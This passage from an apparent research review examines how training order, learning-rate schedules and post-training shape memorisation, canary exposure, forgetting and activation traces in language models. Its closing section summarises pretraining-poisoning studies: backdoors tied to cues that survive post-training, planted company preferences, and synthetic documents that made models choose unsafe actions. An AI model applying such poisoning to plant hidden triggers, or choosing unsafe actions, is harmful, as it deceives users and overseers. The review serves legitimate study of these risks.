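Separate evidence suggests that larger steps leave a stronger trace. *TRAP* (2026) compares models trained at different learning rates once they had reached the same training loss, so differences in memorisation don't arise simply because larger steps had taken some models further through training. On the MedCase dataset, models trained at smaller rates had memorised less. On a set of essays, the smallest rate also led to less memorisation, but the results for the two larger rates were closer together.

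### Tracing one document

The average effect in the OLMo 2 experiment is clear, but the effects of individual documents varied widely. Their standard deviation was 0.0309 nats per token, which is larger than the average. The main test therefore found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, even though its AUC was 0.767.

A document that the test flags may still be unlikely to have been in the training data. If 0.2% of the candidates were in the training data, about the share of chunks that Banaei and colleagues replaced, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms.

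Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. With separate thresholds but no noise correction, the test detected 52.0% of the StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect. With 13 inserted documents and their held-out partners, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the training 80% of the time. An outsider couldn't have the exact comparison model, but reaching the same detection rate would take only 14 pairs using a run with a different seed, or 87 using the published checkpoint from before mid-training.

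Seed noise accounted for only about 12% of the variance in the effects. A larger problem was that the inserted documents, taken together, also changed the model's predictions for unseen documents, and did so unevenly.

### Repeated and similar texts

Repetition made documents much easier to detect. The next table gives results for arXiv papers.

| Copies in the training data | Average effect, nats per token | Found at a false-positive rate of 1% |
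|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect continued to grow almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 with 32. Placing four copies within 1% of the run gave an average effect of 0.0757, close to the result for four copies spread more widely. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

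A model can appear to have trained on a text when it has only trained on similar ones. The inserted papers improved the model's predictions on held-out arXiv papers more than including a paper improved its predictions on that same paper. Predictions improved less on held-out Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, by 0.0107 and 0.0066 nats per token. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, though small differences in how the two runs used their hardware may also have contributed.

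Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which either model had seen. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers wouldn't correct this error, because the whole group had shifted in the same direction. An early text could likewise seem to persist because the model later trained on similar texts.

The experiment inserted thousands of documents together, so it can't show the effect of adding just one. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single document on a small scale. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, from scratch, using eight seeds for each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a single batch with text containing a 194-token passage. In the fourth, they left the data unchanged.

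The replacement was made at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate was at its peak. Fifty steps later, the altered models' loss on the passage was about 0.04 nats lower than that of the unaltered models, and it was lower for all eight seeds, but the difference then decayed. The altered models ended with slightly different parameters but in the same valley of the loss surface, and their loss on held-out text was not detectably different.

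### After post-training

Banaei and colleagues also put both OLMo 2 models through the official post-training, using the same data, order and seeds for each. The average effect fell to 70% of its value before post-training after the models were trained on sample answers, then rose to 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It was 89% at the point in reinforcement learning that matches the released chat model.

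One possible reason for this persistence is that post-training used smaller steps. Under the published settings, its learning rates add up to about a quarter of the mid-training total. Post-training also used a different kind of text, which may interfere less with what the model learned from papers and web pages.

The effects of individual documents changed more than the average effect did. The correlation between a pair's effects before and after post-training was only 0.32. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 overall, and from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts. Documents with strong traces before post-training therefore often had weaker ones afterwards, while others became easier to detect.

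### The same secrets under two schedules

Changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse the effect of when an example appears in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI using canaries, here training examples containing made-up secrets. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. In each of 64 canaries, the correct answer also included an invented customer's name and a random four-digit code that did not appear in the question.

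Each canary appeared eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of a run of 313 updates. The table gives the canaries' median exposure at the end of training, measured against all 10,000 possible codes. The maximum exposure is 13.29, reached when the correct code ranks first.

| When the canaries appeared | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
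| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The late canaries were by far the easiest to recover when the learning rate was constant, but the hardest under cosine decay, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. Their exposure under cosine decay was 1.32, which puts the correct code in about 4,000th place, not much better than chance. If the decay ended at zero, the average learning rate over the last fifth of training was about 3% of the starting rate, so the model could learn little from those canaries.

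The cosine runs started at twice the constant rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the schedule. In further tests on four models that take both images and text, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave both schedules the same warm-up and peak rate, and showed each canary twice. Late canaries again had higher exposure at a constant rate and lower exposure with cosine decay, in every model and for every seed. The total learning rate still differed between the schedules.

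They also measured exposure 16 to 23 updates after each canary's last appearance, so that early and late canaries were about equally old. With cosine decay, exposure was still lower for late canaries, as expected from the smaller steps. At a constant learning rate, it was still higher for late canaries, and neither age nor step size could explain much of that difference.

Some other change during training must therefore make late canaries easier to learn. Earlier canaries may be part of the explanation. In a separate test on a text model, moving 64 other canaries from just after the tested ones to just before them raised exposure for 86% of the tested canaries. But exposure did not rise in a single run with 512 different canaries that each appeared once, so familiarity with the format may not be enough.

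These experiments used random codes, repeated examples and short fine-tuning runs, so the exact medians don't apply to ordinary documents that a model sees once in pretraining. But the reversal shows that we can't interpret an order effect without knowing the learning rate schedule.

### Which part of pretraining a model retains best

Two studies of pretraining also found that the learning rate schedule affects which data the final model retains. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested finished models on their own training batches in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell to a tenth of its peak, fitted the last batches especially well. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the best-fitted batches came slightly before the end of training.

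The learning rate for the Pythia models ended at a tenth of its peak, so the models still took sizeable steps on the last texts. This fits the order effects that later tests found in those models, although earlier tests of exact reproduction had found none.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explained part of the pattern by treating AdamW's final parameters as a weighted average of all its updates. If η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of weight decay, then the weight of update i in a run of n steps is

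ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − ηₙλ)

An update's weight in the final model depends on its size and on how much weight decay shrinks it later. Suppose ηλ is 1/2 at each of three steps, which is far larger than in real training. The updates then have weights of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last one counts most. If ηλ instead falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, all three weights are 1/4. The larger early steps exactly offset the extra shrinkage, much as the two factors cancelled in the OLMo 2 experiment.

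These weights still overstate how much the model retains from early batches, because the best parameters for a batch shift as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness corrected for this by multiplying the square root of the weight by a power of the fraction of training completed. The predicted retention curves correlated at about 0.98 with the measured ones, for models with up to 3.3 billion parameters.

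They then tested whether the curves can show where to put useful data. For each of several schedules, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters, placing a block of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The models predicted new code best when the block came before the drop, where the retention curve was lowest, rather than at the end.

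A retention curve for a finished model combines each batch's initial effect with the share of that effect that remains. It also has no comparison run, so it can show which part of training the model fits best but not how much any batch's effect has faded.

### How to test whether early examples persist

*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) argues that differences in schedule may explain why some studies find that data order matters and others don't. It cites a pretraining experiment in which the benefit of a chosen order held at a constant learning rate but shrank with ordinary decay. A test that separates age from learning rate needs the following steps:

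1. Choose texts that the model has not seen and pair them by source, length and difficulty. Decide at random which text in each pair to insert, and when.
2. Keep a control run with the same starting parameters, data order and schedule. Replace existing text instead of adding to it, so that later examples stay in the same batches.
3. Score both texts in both runs at many checkpoints. Include one just before the insertion, where the effect should be zero, and one immediately after it, to catch the peak.
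4. Vary the learning rate at exposure separately from the training that follows. *Octen-WebGR* compares exposures with nearly the same total learning rate still to come, made at 79% of the peak rate in one run and 35% in another. Repeating the whole test under a second schedule is another option.
5. Report the full schedule, the learning rate at each insertion, and both the number of updates and the total learning rate that followed. For repeated texts, also report the number and spacing of the copies.

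## Effects of early data that remain after recall fades

A model can fail a recall test for a text and still differ from a model that never trained on it. Researchers have found such differences in models' internal activations, the later return of forgotten text, how well skills survive further training, and behaviours planted during pretraining. Most of these experiments manipulate whole groups of examples, so they can show that early data still matter but not which document is responsible.

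### Training order in a model's activations

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned about something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings so that nothing from pretraining could reveal the answer. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about one group at a time, for five epochs each. They used no learning-rate schedule, so a falling rate can't explain differences between early and late groups.

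Afterwards they gave the model a new kind of question, such as what one of the names means, and averaged its activations over the names in each group. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the exact order in which the model had trained on the groups. The direction was roughly the same in four independent runs with different names, which suggests that it already existed in the pretrained model.

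Groups of names can have different average activations even when the activations for individual names overlap heavily. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that use the activations for a single name to predict which of two stages it came from. They trained each probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. The probes distinguished first-stage from last-stage names with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the earliest ones.

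The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together. Nothing in this training rewarded keeping the groups apart, yet new probes still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a version with more natural names and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%.

To find out what the direction measures, Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the earlier groups as a seventh stage. The group's average moved to the most recent end, whereas it should have stayed where it was if the direction reflected when the model first saw a name. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also pushed its average further that way, so the direction seems to reflect both recency and the amount of training. But neither explains what remained after the mixed training, when the model had seen all the groups equally recently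 and equally often. The researchers leave that question open.

The model might simply be more confident about names it saw recently. To check, the researchers picked names so that both stages had the same mix of values on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence, and trained new probes on them. They did the same for six measures of the activations, such as their overall size. In both cases, at only two or three of the last ten token positions, accuracy fell further than with random samples of the same size. Matching the probabilities of the preceding tokens, which determine the loss on them, made almost no difference at most positions. Matching the confidence and variety of the text the model generated next lowered accuracy by several percentage points, but most of the signal remained. When the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, the probes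 did no better than guessing.

A separate test looked for traces of exact training examples. Each name appeared in two training stages with different questions, and the probes had to tell which stage had contained a given question. They were right only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. The lasting trace therefore reflects the stage in which the model learned about a name rather than a particular example.

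The trace also appeared when the model trained on each example only once, and in other models with up to 8 billion parameters. But every experiment used fine-tuning in separate stages on simple data. Pretraining usually mixes its sources throughout, and a probe needs examples whose training stage is already known, so the method can't yet show when a model trained on an ordinary pretraining document.

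### Forgotten text that returns

Text that a model no longer reproduces can become recoverable again. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each address only once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on them. At ten points during training, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and checked whether its continuations contained any of the addresses.

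Some addresses appeared in the output soon after the model trained on them, vanished by a later checkpoint, and then came back. Borkar and colleagues observed this when later training text shared token sequences with the address. Other addresses did not appear at first but became extractable later, a pattern they call assisted memorisation. In some settings, it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. Late in training, it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. The learning rate was falling to zero by then, which may partly explain why the model memorised so few new addresses immediately.

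The causal evidence concerns the assisted addresses, not the ones that vanished and returned. Borkar and colleagues found 177 assisted addresses across 30 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they repeated the training from the previous checkpoint without the text that contained names from those addresses. All but 10 of the addresses then stayed unextractable.

Part of that drop may come from changing the training data. In another test, the researchers repeated the later training with fresh data seven times for each of four assisted addresses. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the trials, even though they had not filtered out overlapping names. Whether an address returns therefore depends partly on chance, but many different sets of later text can trigger its return.

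Whether an address can be extracted can also depend on the other text in the training data. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing sets of addresses, with each set containing all the previous ones. They extracted over seven times as many of the first set's addresses from the model trained on the full collection as from the model trained on the first set alone. When they removed the extracted addresses and retrained, they extracted addresses from the new model that they had not extracted from the old one.

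Unlike most of the evidence in this section, these results involve individual texts, but they don't measure how much one appearance of an address contributed. Later text containing "john" and a familiar company domain might let a model assemble an address it had never seen. Ruling this out requires a comparison model trained on the later text but not on the address.

"Forgotten" should therefore describe the result of a particular test at a particular checkpoint. Failing to extract a text with one set of prompts doesn't show that the text no longer affects the parameters, or that it will stay unextractable after more training. Borkar and colleagues warn that such a failure can give a false impression of privacy, and recommend that audits cover data from the whole training history.

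### Early exposure and later robustness

Two models can perform equally well on a skill and lose it at different rates. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* by training models in three stages. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained it on a smaller dataset to teach a skill, and finally fine-tuned it on something else. In one version, post-training used text about music and the final stage used text about chemistry. The models differed in how much of the music text they had also seen during pretraining, from none to one full pass.

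Feng and colleagues continued post-training until the loss on new music text stopped improving. The models then performed almost equally well, regardless of how much music text they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, however, the models that had seen more of it had lower losses on music.

Those models had also seen more music text in total, so the researchers ran a second comparison in which every model trained on the music data exactly once, with the data divided between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. A developer who wants both strong immediate performance and good retention has to split the data between the two stages.

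Early exposure also improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one in all four dataset combinations tested at this size. Results for models with a billion parameters were less uniform. Early exposure helped when post-training used music text or a modern mixture of instructions, but it did not clearly improve retention with FLAN, an older instruction dataset.

A result from a larger model suggests how big the effect could be. Feng and colleagues took OLMo 2 7B after its training on sample answers, fine-tuned it on chemistry, and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of those answers. Among answers it had predicted equally well before the chemistry stage, the model forgot those already familiar to the pretrained model about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, and an answer can be familiar because it is easy to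 predict, even if pretraining contained nothing like it.

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of a weight from each layer. Take a single feature with weights a and b, where the output is abx for an input x and the correct output is 4x. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients are

gradient for a = (ab − 4) b x², gradient for b = (ab − 4) a x²

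If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, and the network never learns the feature. If both weights are 0.1 and x is 1, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises them to about 0.14, and they keep growing. If x is zero in all later data, the gradients are zero again, so later training can't erase what the network has learned.

In the full account, some features matter only for the post-training data. All three stages use the other features, but at different strengths. Pretraining learns the strongest features first and leaves the weakest near zero. Without early exposure, the network doesn't learn the specialised features, so post-training has to alter the shared ones, and the final stage alters them again. With early exposure, post-training can use specialised features that already exist, and the final stage doesn't change them.

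A small amount of early data can be enough if the specialised feature is strong. A feature with a strength of 10 in data that make up 5% of the pretraining mixture has an effective strength of 0.5, which may exceed that of a weak shared feature. In the idealised model, a network with early exposure forgets nothing in the final stage. But real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, and real fine-tuning data rarely lack a feature entirely, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

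The experiments trace the effect to a dataset as a whole, not to individual documents. "Early" here means during pretraining rather than after it, so the results don't show whether the first part of pretraining matters more than the last.

### Behaviours planted in pretraining

Most of the average effect in the OLMo 2 insertion experiment survived post-training, but the persistence of planted behaviours varies much more.

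Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. In some runs, synthetic documents about AI systems made up about 1% of the data. The systems in these documents behaved well in one run and badly in another. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the model trained without the added documents chose the unsafe action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved systems and 51% for the one trained on documents about badly behaved systems.

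All the models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model without added documents chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. After post-training, the model trained on the bad examples also chose unsafe actions less often than the model without added documents. Early data can thus leave a difference between two models even when the behaviour it first encouraged does not persist.

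The good examples did not have to be added early. After post-training, models that had seen them throughout chose the unsafe action 13.2% of the time on one version of the test. A model that saw about a tenth as many, all in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, chose it 15.2% of the time. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so the two-point gap may be noise. By comparing these models, they traced the effect to a set of documents and a stage of training.

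Other planted effects mostly disappear. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between competing companies and measured how much these preferences shifted the models' answers before and after training on ordinary sample conversations.

| Parameters | Shift before, percentage points | Shift after, percentage points | Share left |
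|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The initial shift was about the same at every model size, but the larger models generally kept less of it. Each figure is an average over 20 test items for each of three pairs of companies, so the smallest remaining shifts are uncertain.

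A behaviour tied to a specific cue can last much longer. For a model with 4 billion parameters, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the percentage of prompts that produced the planted behaviour in at least one of 32 attempts. For one cue, the rate was 92.0% after training on sample answers, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For another cue, the rate stayed between 10% and 14%. Before post-training, both behaviours were rare because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which they appear, so the planted data would have seemed to have little effect if only the pretrained model had been tested.

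Feng and colleagues' theory may explain the contrast. Ordinary post-training data rarely contain an unusual cue, so they may not change the response to it, whereas a preference between well-known companies probably relies on features that many conversations use. No experiment has tested this explanation on both kinds of behaviour in the same model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study of planted behaviours, found signs that continued training on clean data may eventually remove them in some settings, but did not test realistic post-training.

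In all these experiments, the researchers knew where the behaviour came from because they had deliberately trained it in. They compared models trained with and without a whole set of documents, and the differences are good evidence that the set had a lasting effect. Someone who found the same behaviour in a finished model would still have to work out which documents caused it.
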